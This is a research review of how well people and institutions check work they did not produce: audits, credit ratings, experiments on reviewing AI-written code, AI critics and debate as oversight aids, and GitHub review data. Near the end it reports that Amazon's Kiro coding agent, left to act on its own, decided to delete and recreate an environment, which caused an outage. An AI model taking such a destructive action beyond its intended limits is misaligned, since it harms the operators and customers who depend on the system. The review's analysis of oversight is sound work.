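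After ChatGPT's release, projects with public code became 17 percentage points less likely to hire a top-tier audit firm, apparently because AI tools let them check more of their own code. Using the release to estimate the benefit of a top-tier audit works only if the release affected hacks solely by changing which auditors projects hired. But teams that check their own code better should suffer fewer hacks whichever auditor they hire, which would hide some of that benefit. Attackers could also use ChatGPT to read public code, which would exaggerate the benefit.

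The researchers used the same event to study bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find flaws, usually after launch. If ChatGPT changed both the use of bounties and the choice of auditor, the researchers can't use it to isolate the effect of either. The estimate is also implausible, because it implies that a bounty programme cuts the risk of a hack by 28 percentage points, when only 4% of projects were hacked in their first six months. A simpler comparison put the reduction at 0.4 points, which is more plausible, though projects that pay bounties may be better run in other ways.

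Auditors lose fairly little market share after a project they audited is hacked. A firm's share fell by about 4.2 percentage points in the three months after a hack, but the researchers found no significant loss after six months.

### What auditors and tools found or missed

Across 8,749 audit reports from 2017 to mid-2023, auditors listed on average 6.7 issues per report, of which fewer than one was major or critical. Clients fixed about two-thirds of the major issues before the report came out. Investors seem to value these reports, since token prices rose roughly 3% to 5% around their release for the few large projects with price data.

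None of this measures how many flaws the auditors missed. Feng and colleagues examined 43 audited projects that attackers had exploited. Seven of the audit reports had mentioned the exploited flaw. In 11 other cases the auditors had looked for that kind of flaw without finding it, and the remaining 25 reports did not mention it. Of the seven projects that had a warning, only two had apparently fixed the problem, and three had done nothing even though the auditor had understood the danger.

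Automated tools used to be of little help in finding serious flaws. In a test presented at a 2024 software engineering conference, five tools could have prevented only 8% of 127 major attacks. A 2023 study of 516 vulnerabilities also found that existing tools could not detect most of the exploitable ones. Those tools mostly searched for known patterns of error, but many costly flaws are specific to what a program is meant to do.

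The projects in Landsman's sample all launched before February 2025, so their hack rates are weak evidence of what an audit with the help of current models is worth. Landsman and colleagues also ran their own test of OpenAI's GPT models and concluded that such models could substantially help teams check contracts in-house. The discovery of the Zcash flaw with Claude Opus 4.8 is a more recent success, but one success, like one hack, cannot show how often audits succeed or fail.

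### Downgrades of structured securities and corporate bonds

A rating is a forecast, so some downgrades are normal. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) compares Moody's ratings of structured securities (CDOs, mortgage securities and other products built from pools of debt) with its ratings of corporate bonds, which serve as the baseline for normal downgrades. The data end on 22 September 2008, a week after Lehman Brothers failed.

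| Year | Structured securities downgraded | Average cut, in notches | Corporate bonds downgraded | Average cut, in notches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 4.1% | 2.9 | 30.2% | 1.8 |
| 2006 | 1.2% | 2.5 | 13.9% | 1.3 |
| 2007 | 7.2% | 4.7 | 11.2% | 1.4 |
| 2008, to September | 6.7% | 5.6 | 10.4% | 2.2 |

In 2007, Moody's downgraded a smaller share of structured securities than of corporate bonds, but it cut the structured securities' ratings by more than three times as many notches (steps on the rating scale). Nearly a third of the structured downgrades in 2008 were of securities rated AAA, a grade that corporate bonds have very rarely lost.

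The 6.7% for 2008 is probably much too low. It is based on a total of 442,908 structured securities outstanding that January, but elsewhere the paper puts the total at 111,988. With the smaller total, the share would be about 26%.

CDOs backed by high-yield corporate bonds had already done badly in the recession of 2001–2002. They accounted for 31% of downgrades of structured securities in 2002, and by 2003 sales of new ones had fallen to 2.4% of their 2000 peak. Benmelech and Dlugosz take this as a sign that the models had underestimated how badly the assets would do in a recession. Issuers then turned to other assets. In the CDOs of asset-backed securities that Benmelech and Dlugosz examined, 70% of the holdings were home-loan securities and 19% were tranches of other CDOs.

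Corporate bonds are an imperfect benchmark because the crisis began in housing, and its worst effects had not yet reached many companies by September 2008. But even in 2002, when Moody's downgraded almost a third of all corporate bonds, the average cut was less than two notches, so a bad year for borrowers doesn't by itself explain cuts of five or six.

### One rating or two

Economists distinguish two ways competition can inflate ratings. In rating shopping, each agency gives its honest opinion, and the issuer publishes only the best ones. In rating catering, an agency raises its rating to keep the business. If shopping is the main problem, securities with a single rating should perform worse, because the issuer may have left out a lower rating from another agency. A second rating gives little assurance if catering is the main problem, since both agencies may have raised their ratings.

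Benmelech and Dlugosz tested for ratings shopping with 30,499 securities held by 534 CDOs. After they controlled for the type of security and the year of issue, securities with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with more ratings. Among AAA securities, the difference was 13.8 points. Without those controls, securities with more ratings were downgraded more often. By January 2008, agencies had downgraded 12.8% of the securities with one rating, 16.2% of those with two and 21.8% of those with three. The adjusted result fits shopping, but only about 6% of the securities had a single rating, so shopping can't explain most of the collapse.

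Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found the opposite for CDOs themselves. They studied the AAA tranches of 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, worth $1.8 trillion. One of their measures was the "event of default", a formal notice that a deal has broken one of the conditions in its prospectus. The odds of such a notice for CDOs rated by Moody's or S&P alone were 0.28 times the odds for CDOs rated by both, or 0.37 times after adjusting for the interest rate investors had demanded. Investors had expected the reverse and had asked for about 0.05 percentage points more interest on deals with one rating.

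The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Benmelech and Dlugosz looked at the securities inside CDOs, and their ratings data stop in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues looked at the CDO tranches that investors bought and followed their ratings until June 2010. Their result also held when they kept only CDOs backed by asset-backed securities. Their test is more relevant to somebody deciding whether to trust a CDO's rating. An event of default also has the advantage of not depending on a rating agency's opinion.

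The second rating did not necessarily do any harm. Only 11% of the deals had a single rating, and Griffin and colleagues suggest that issuers may have sought two ratings for marginal deals or aimed such deals at less sophisticated buyers. Audits present the same selection problem.

The best evidence for catering comes from 716 CDOs for which the researchers had both agencies' assumptions. The two agencies' default probabilities for the same deal differed by an average of 30%, and their default correlations differed by 57%. Under a common model, these differences would have changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%. Yet in the larger sample, among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA ratings to 96% by value.

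The agencies reached agreement partly by departing from their models. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P typically went about 7% above its own model. Moody's made a smaller adjustment, about 3.5%, when S&P's assumptions about the assets were 10% more generous. After the crash, the agency that had originally judged a deal's assets more harshly tended to downgrade the deal further. The original disagreement was therefore informative, but a buyer who saw two matching AAA ratings had no way of knowing about it.

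### How far the ratings departed from the model

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the AAA share given by one rating agency's model with the share the agency actually granted, using data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The correlation was only 0.49. Their later work with Nickerson identifies the agency as S&P. To check that the agency's model was reasonably standard, they built a simple simulation of their own, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's.

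On average, the AAA tranche took up 12.1 percentage points more of the deal than the model allowed. The agency made the largest adjustments where the model allowed the smallest AAA tranches. In the weakest fifth of deals, the agency granted AAA ratings to 69.4% of the deal, compared with the 42.6% the model allowed. In the strongest fifth, the model allowed about 85% and the agency made almost no adjustment.

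CDOs with larger adjustments to the model's result later had worse downgrades. Analysts can have good reasons to overrule a model, such as an experienced deal manager or insurance that the model leaves out, but these factors did not explain the adjustments. The model's unadjusted result would have given investors a better forecast.

The agency also applied its own standard loosely. Of the AAA CDOs that closed before April 2007, only 1.4% met its reported limit on the probability of default for that grade, and most of the rest met only the limit for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standard, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, and the 916 CDOs would have been worth about $86 billion less.

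*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares the assumptions that two departments of the same agency made about collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). The ratings department assessed new deals, and the surveillance department monitored them afterwards. The ratings department made more favourable assumptions. Changes in a deal's assets, long gaps between reports and the market's collapse in 2007 did not explain the difference. A CDO was more likely to be downgraded later if the ratings department's assumptions had been more favourable than the surveillance department's.

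### The securities that ended up inside CDOs

Faltin-Traeger and Mayer (2012), in *Lemons and CDOs*, asked whether CDOs had collected unusually bad assets. They compared the holdings of 528 CDOs and CDO-squareds issued from 2005 to 2007 with other asset-backed securities in a database of more than 84,000. Among securities with the same initial rating, those inside a CDO were downgraded at least twice as severely as those outside. Securities inside CDO-squareds did even worse.

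Buyers could see part of the danger in advance because the securities inside CDOs had paid higher interest from the start. But after the researchers controlled for the interest rate and many other observable features, their downgrades were still 50% to 100% more severe. A buyer who compared every available characteristic would therefore have missed much of the difference.

This is roughly what would happen if banks, like the one in Arora and colleagues' model, used their private knowledge to put the bad assets where they hurt buyers most. The data can't show that they did so deliberately. CDO managers may have unknowingly favored assets with a type of risk that neither ratings nor interest rates captured.

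The worst-performing securities appeared both in CDOs that owned their assets and in synthetic CDOs, which only bet on them. Their downgrades were about two and a half times as severe as the average, even though they had an average of 2.5 ratings each, compared with 2.1 for securities outside CDOs.

Both this study and the one by Benmelech and Dlugosz relied on a list of CDO holdings published by the investment firm Pershing Square, so they are not independent. The list covers only CDOs insured by two companies, Ambac and MBIA, and other CDOs may have held better or worse assets.

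### Wrong models, bad incentives or too much complexity

Ratings could have been too high because the models were wrong, because the agencies had reasons to be generous, or because the products were too complicated for anyone to assess. Many of these findings fit all three explanations. All three predict that AAA securities would do badly once house prices fell. They also predict the poor results of CDO-squareds, because an extra layer magnifies model errors, gives sellers another place to put bad assets and makes the product harder to understand.

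The comparison of the two departments best distinguishes between the explanations, because both worked for the same agency and assessed the same kind of product but had different financial incentives. A flawed model or a baffling product would not explain why the department that handled new business was more optimistic. The adjustments also suggest that incentives influenced ratings, since they helped issuers and made the forecasts worse, as does S&P's tendency to move towards Moody's when Moody's was more lenient.

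But generous adjustments can't account for most of the losses. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer cite an estimate that CDOs worth $641 billion would eventually lose $420 billion, or about 66%. If the AAA tranche makes up 75% of such a deal, the lower tranches absorb the first 25 points of the loss and the AAA tranche loses 55% of its value. Without the 12 points that S&P added, on average, to the AAA share its model allowed, the tranche would still lose 46%. The model must therefore have been badly wrong too, although the 12 points are an average over many kinds of CDO and the true figure for these deals may differ.

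Incentives may also have affected the models. Benmelech and Dlugosz quote industry analysts who complained in 2005 that S&P assumed no correlation between companies in different industries. The analysts thought this explained why S&P dominated that part of the market. An agency that wins business with a lenient assumption has little reason to correct it, and nobody has to overrule the model to get a generous rating. Statistics on adjustments would not include this effect, so they probably understate the role of incentives.

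Complexity has the weakest support as a separate cause. Securities backed directly by first mortgages or home equity loans accounted for 61% of the structured downgrades in 2008, so ratings failed on a large scale even without a second layer of securitization. The agencies' private assumptions also predicted which agency would later downgrade a deal further. If the products had been impossible to assess, those assumptions should have done little better than chance.

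Complexity could still have made the other problems worse. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer cite a theoretical argument that complexity gives issuers more room to shop for ratings, even if every agency is honest. Suppose two agencies make independent errors with a standard deviation of one notch, and the issuer publishes only the higher rating. Published ratings will be 0.56 notches too high on average. If a more complicated product doubles the size of the errors while the agencies keep the same standards, the bias doubles to 1.13 notches.

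## Experiments: how well people check work they did not produce

In an experiment, researchers can plant flaws and count how many of them people find, whereas loss figures for rated securities and audited contracts don't show how many flaws there were to find. Researchers can also randomly assign people to conditions, which avoids the selection problems that made the audit and ratings figures hard to interpret.

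### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check because of an error in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, which means it passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs or question the agent before submitting it.

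The reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more defects.

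Few of the participants were simply careless. Across all the tasks, they did some checking beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 cases. But in 23 cases the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own work, and in five cases participants produced output that exposed the defect without realizing what it meant. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. A participant had to either spot the mistake in the code or enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

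After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed. They did better in the second round.

| Stage reached | First round (36 silent defects) | Second round (35 silent defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required test | 33 | 32 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the defect | 11 | 19 |
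| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

The amount of checking hardly changed, but people got better at choosing what to test and at reading the results. The improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice. Average confidence on these tasks stayed almost the same, at 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

People who rated themselves as beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

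In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of code changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision. They accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex.

### Checking a specification instead of the code

Formal verification can spare reviewers from reading all the code, but somebody still has to judge the specification. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested a small version of that task with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that states something that must be true. Each programmer saw ten short functions and judged whether an AI-written assertion about each function's result was right.

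Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both cases. One function listed the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. Of the people who saw its correct assertion, 92% recognized it as correct. Only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed that it would raise a false alarm if a shared item appeared twice in the first list.

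At these error rates, approval is only weak evidence that the work is correct. Suppose that one assertion in ten is wrong. Reviewers who performed like these programmers would reject about half of the wrong assertions and about a quarter of the good ones. Of the assertions they approved, 7% would still be wrong, compared with 10% before the review.

Some of the assertions came with an AI-written comment explaining them in plain English. Accurate comments did not significantly improve people's judgments, and comments that left out part of what the assertion required led to worse judgments than accurate ones did. The incomplete comments also raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment.

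In a follow-up, ten programmers talked through their reasoning on five functions each. They mostly compared the assertion with the function's description, clause by clause. This works when a requirement is missing but less well when the logic is subtly wrong. When they relied at least partly on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

Kaufman and Murali found no sign that experienced programmers judged assertions better, whereas skill did seem to matter in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants in the first study only had to give a verdict, while those in the second had to produce a working repair. Kaufman and Murali's assertions came from the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and participants spent only about two minutes on each. An engineer with an hour to spend on one specification would presumably do better, but the result is still a warning to anyone who relies on formal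 verification.

### What people learn when AI writes the code

Reviewers also depend on what they learned before the review. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, with written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

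The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, which is fairly large for an experiment of this kind. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, probably because the people without AI had more practice. They ran into a median of three errors during the tasks and had to work out what was wrong, compared with a median of one in the AI group.

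An approver needs debugging and code-reading skills when a change looks suspicious. A developer who learns a library mainly by having AI use it may later have to approve AI-written code that depends on it, with a weaker idea of how that code could fail. Shen and Tamkin did not test this directly, because nobody in their experiment reviewed another person's code. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would close after months of real work.

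Scores in the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, and took about two and a half minutes longer. Two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more motivated ones may have chosen the approaches that scored higher.

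Coding agents seem to have a similar effect. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a web game resembling tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code, and others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent users met more of the game's requirements but scored much lower (by more than 0.8 standard deviations) on questions about their own code.

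Novices with an agent produced code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less. A good program is therefore no longer much evidence that the person who submitted it can explain it. All the students then had to extend their program with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better, but they had started with better programs, and they did worse after the researchers adjusted for that difference.

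In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of the students who worked without AI accurately recalled a line of their code right after the session, compared with 48% of those who had used ChatGPT. The students without AI also spent longer on the work (24 minutes versus 16), which may explain part of the gap. Recalling a line is also a much weaker test than judging whether it is correct.

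### Automation bias and accountability

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied automation bias in the 1990s, partly with airline pilots in simulators. They distinguished errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which people follow the machine's advice despite evidence against it. A developer who hands over code with an unnoticed defect because the checks passed has made an error of omission.

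Bodkin and colleagues expect comprehension audits to make staff check more, citing Mosier's 1996 finding about people who see themselves as accountable. Assigning accountability seems less reliable. In a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier's team, holding some of them accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

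In a later experiment with students, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reduced errors by holding participants accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. What a signer is accountable for may therefore matter as much as the requirement to sign. For example, an engineer whose manager counts merged changes has a reason to rush reviews.

A visible failure may make people check more carefully only for a short time. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. It is consistent with older research on automation, which found that people monitor a machine less closely after it has performed well.

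People can often fix a bug once they know it exists. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students on an introductory programming course. They warned the students that the AI was likely to make mistakes, then replaced much of its correct code with versions containing a small planted bug. Students tended to edit these versions directly, and their next attempt succeeded more often than after a failure caused by their own prompt. They already knew from failing tests that something was wrong, so the study measures repair, not detection. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues found it harder to notice silent defects than to fix them, and fixed 26 of the 30 that they recognized through targeted tests.

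Labelling code as AI-written has had mixed results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which people who were told that code came from an AI searched and verified more, but also had a higher workload. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, labelling a revision as written by a person or by an AI had no statistically supported effect on whether reviewers accepted it. These findings are compatible, because people can check code more closely and still reach the same verdict.

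General distrust of AI may not be enough if reviewers have little to check its work with. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users judged AI-written data analyses from plain-English explanations of the code. The researchers encouraged the users to distrust the AI, gave them an incentive to do so, and concluded that formats other than plain English might support more reliable judgments.

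Research outside programming gives some support to interfaces that slow reviewers down. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think harder before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs, but they gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. The study used decisions about nutrition, and an engineer with hundreds of changes to review might soon learn to click through the extra step.

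### AI critics and AI debaters

In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of AI-written code. People who used it wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone and reported fewer imaginary problems than the model did by itself. The result suggested that a second AI system could point reviewers to flaws they would otherwise miss.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professionals reviewed code with planted problems, sometimes starting from an AI-written review. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the AI reviews drew people's attention to particular places and helped them find more of the minor problems, but no more of the serious ones. The reviewers also did not save time or become more confident. A critique can therefore help reviewers find problems but also narrow where they look. The models tested are now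 old, and a current one would probably point to more of the serious flaws, but reviewers might still stop looking once they had dealt with its list.

Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that a debate between two AI systems helped people answer questions about stories they had not read. They also tested "consultancy", in which one AI system argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that judges in Khan's study became less accurate as the consultant became stronger, because they agreed with it more often.

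Recchia and colleagues then tried a setting closer to ordinary use, in which people know that the AI is usually right. They recruited 192 people online and gave them hard questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Before talking to the model, half of the participants read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

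The two results are consistent because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong. For example, a loss of 5 percentage points on the questions it got right would cancel a gain of 15 points on the questions it got wrong. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm missed errors and false alarms do. For a bridge design or a contract holding $200 million, catching an extra error may justify a few more false alarms.

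In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's long answers by researching them online, and some participants got guidance from GPT-4 on how to do this. Participants with and without guidance became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI model beat both the model and people working alone. They found that participants could have done well by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn more. Their paper also cites a review of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. The combination of people and AI beat both when people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A company that wants to know what its approval step adds should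 therefore compare it with accepting all the AI's work, as well as with having no AI.

Later trials of debate with human judges have had moderately positive results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. The human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

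*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured human judges' beliefs before and after the debate. On questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still wrong about two times in five. Accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the paper's own statistical test gives a p-value of 1.0 for that rise, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that the benefit carried over. Judges who were highly confident after the debate were more likely to be right, whereas confidence had shown no such connection with accuracy when programmers judged assertions.

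These debates were about factual questions with known answers. Approving a large software change usually doesn't come down to a single question, so someone would first have to break the decision into claims that the debaters could dispute.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The programming experiments mostly used single functions or small programs, with every requirement on one page. They provide almost no evidence about failures caused by interactions between parts of a system, such as when an obscure debugging setting crashed Anthropic's training jobs. Reviewers of a large codebase would probably miss more than the participants did, because they have to work out which distant parts of the system a change affects.

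Defects were also far more common in these experiments than in most real work. Two-thirds of the tasks in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues started with faulty code, and one participant said that failing a task in the first round made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Half of the assertions in the study by Kaufman and Murali were wrong. If only 1% were wrong and the error rates stayed the same, reviewers checking 1,000 assertions would catch 5 of the 10 bad ones and reject 258 good ones. Few teams would tolerate so many false alarms, so reviewers would learn to object less often and would then probably catch fewer than 5.

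Low stakes may bias the results in the other direction. Another participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check serious work more carefully. An engineer who will be woken at night when the system fails has a stronger reason to check carefully. But that engineer may also have a deadline and forty other changes to read, and these experiments did not reproduce that pressure.

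Real reviewers also know their project. They may remember why a colleague wrote a strange-looking line, or that a similar change caused an outage last year, and they can ask whoever requested the work what it is for. Participants who first saw the code that day had none of this knowledge. Project knowledge is probably the biggest reason to expect experienced staff to do better than the laboratory figures, but people gain it largely by writing and fixing code themselves.

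A company could measure how often its own reviewers catch defects by planting harmless ones in ordinary pull requests and removing them before release. To keep the defects realistically rare, it might plant one in every hundred changes. Testing reviewers on 100 defects would then take 10,000 changes. A small team would need years to produce that many, but a company with thousands of AI-written changes a week could do it in a month or two.

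## Records from software organisations: review of AI-written code and disputed outages

Few companies plant defects to see what their reviewers miss, and fewer would publish the results. But GitHub keeps a public record of who reviewed each change to an open-source project and what they wrote, so researchers can at least measure how much reviewing people do. After an outage, companies sometimes explain which approvals the faulty change had passed.

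### How often people still review a change

Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 GitHub repositories belonging to 224 organisations that do prominent AI work. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in general use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged change as reviewed if a human other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

They detected AI use from the traces that coding tools leave, such as a line crediting an AI as co-author. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of changes had such a trace. The true share must be higher, because some tools leave no trace by default and a common way of merging changes erases the traces that others leave.

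About 80% of changes without detected AI use got a human review, much as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower. But this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted each repository by its number of active core contributors instead of its number of changes. In June 2026, for example, the rates were 78.8% without AI and 71.2% with it when every change counted equally, and 78.2% and 78.1% when weighted by contributors. The gap therefore seems to come from projects that merge many AI-assisted changes for the size of their team.

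Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but fewer than 30% by the spring of 2026. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter of the study, the rate fell less, to a median of about 40%. Bodkin and colleagues defined these accounts by volume alone, so some may submit routine automated updates that nobody needs to read closely. The accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

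Across all three groups, the share of merged changes with a human review fell from 76% in early 2024 to 69% in the second quarter of 2026, but in the 332 continuously active repositories it rose slightly, from 76.4% to 78.5%. The overall decline therefore comes from projects that have appeared or become busy since early 2024, not from established teams giving up review. This is more reassuring than the overall figures, although a ten-second approval counts the same as an hour-long review.

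### Fewer comments on more code

In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 inline comments per thousand lines of reviewed code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. Bodkin and colleagues say this suggests reduced attention. But longer changes would also lower the rate per line, even if reviewers wrote as much about each change as before. Dividing the study's monthly totals by the number of reviewed changes shows that changes became longer and that reviewers wrote less about each one.

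| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Reviewers now leave about a quarter fewer comments on each change, but most of the fall in comments relative to code length comes from changes getting longer. The average AI-assisted change is more than twice as long as the average change in early 2024, and reviewers comment on it about as often as on a shorter change with no detected AI use.

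Longer changes are only a partial excuse, because a reviewer who spends the same half hour on twice as many lines gives each line half the attention, and the extra lines can contain flaws too. However, the line counts include generated files and copied libraries, which people seldom read. Some discussion may also have moved out of the public record, for instance when an engineer asks an agent to fix something instead of leaving a comment. Only 20–26% of changes outside the bulk accounts received any inline comment, so a minority of changes determines these averages.

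The similarity between the two groups in 2026 is also hard to interpret, because the "no AI detected" group certainly includes some AI-written code. The study has no data on defects. Bodkin and colleagues cite 2014 research in which participation in reviews predicted how many defects appeared after release, so the decline is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that more defects are getting through.

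### Figures from companies with something to sell

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports on a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies. Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, ran the survey in July and August 2026. Of the respondents, 81% said that their organisation had had an outage or other production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Respondents also reported that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before engineers fully understood it, and that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code.

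These are managers' impressions, and Undo benefits if customers believe that debugging is the bottleneck. It is also unclear how a manager would know what share of the code the team had fully understood. The 81% figure especially needs a comparison with incidents linked to human-written code, because large companies with complicated systems had regular outages before they adopted AI.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which sells software that tracks how employees work. After workers adopted AI tools, their time on email and messaging more than doubled, and their uninterrupted, focused work, which careful review requires, fell by 9%. But the workers were not all engineers, and people who adopt AI tools may have been getting busier anyway.

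### Amazon and the Financial Times

Two disputes in early 2026 show how difficult it is to trace an outage to AI from outside a company.

The first concerned an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported in February that it had lasted 13 hours, citing four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes by itself, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that this was the second disruption in recent months to involve AI tools. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

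Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said somebody had misconfigured an access role, which could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said the interruption had affected only the service customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

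The two accounts of the December incident are compatible. An agent can make a destructive decision because a person gave it too much access, and Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted anything. Whether to call that an AI error or a user error is mostly a question of blame, and Amazon has a commercial reason to call it a user error because it sells such agents to its own customers. One of Amazon's remedies was to require peer review for production access, which suggests that nobody else had needed to approve the access beforehand. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how well people review AI-written work, because there may have been no review.

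The second dispute followed a run of outages on Amazon's shopping site in early March. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* cites other outlets' figures of 120,000 lost orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. The Financial Times reported that a briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Roytburg, the newspaper had seen two versions of the document, and someone had removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a further claim that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

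Amazon rejected most of this. It said that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting had involved AI tools, and that none had involved AI-written code. In the one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company also said that AWS was not affected, that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and that the newspaper had corrected some of its initial claims.

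Amazon's denial and the briefing note conflict partly because they describe different things. The denial covers a few outages within about a week, whereas the note reportedly referred to a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. "AI-assisted changes" is also a broader category than "AI-written code", since it could include code that an engineer typed entirely by hand after asking an AI what to do. Even Amazon's claim about AI-written code depends on the company knowing who or what wrote each line, and traces of AI use are easy to lose.

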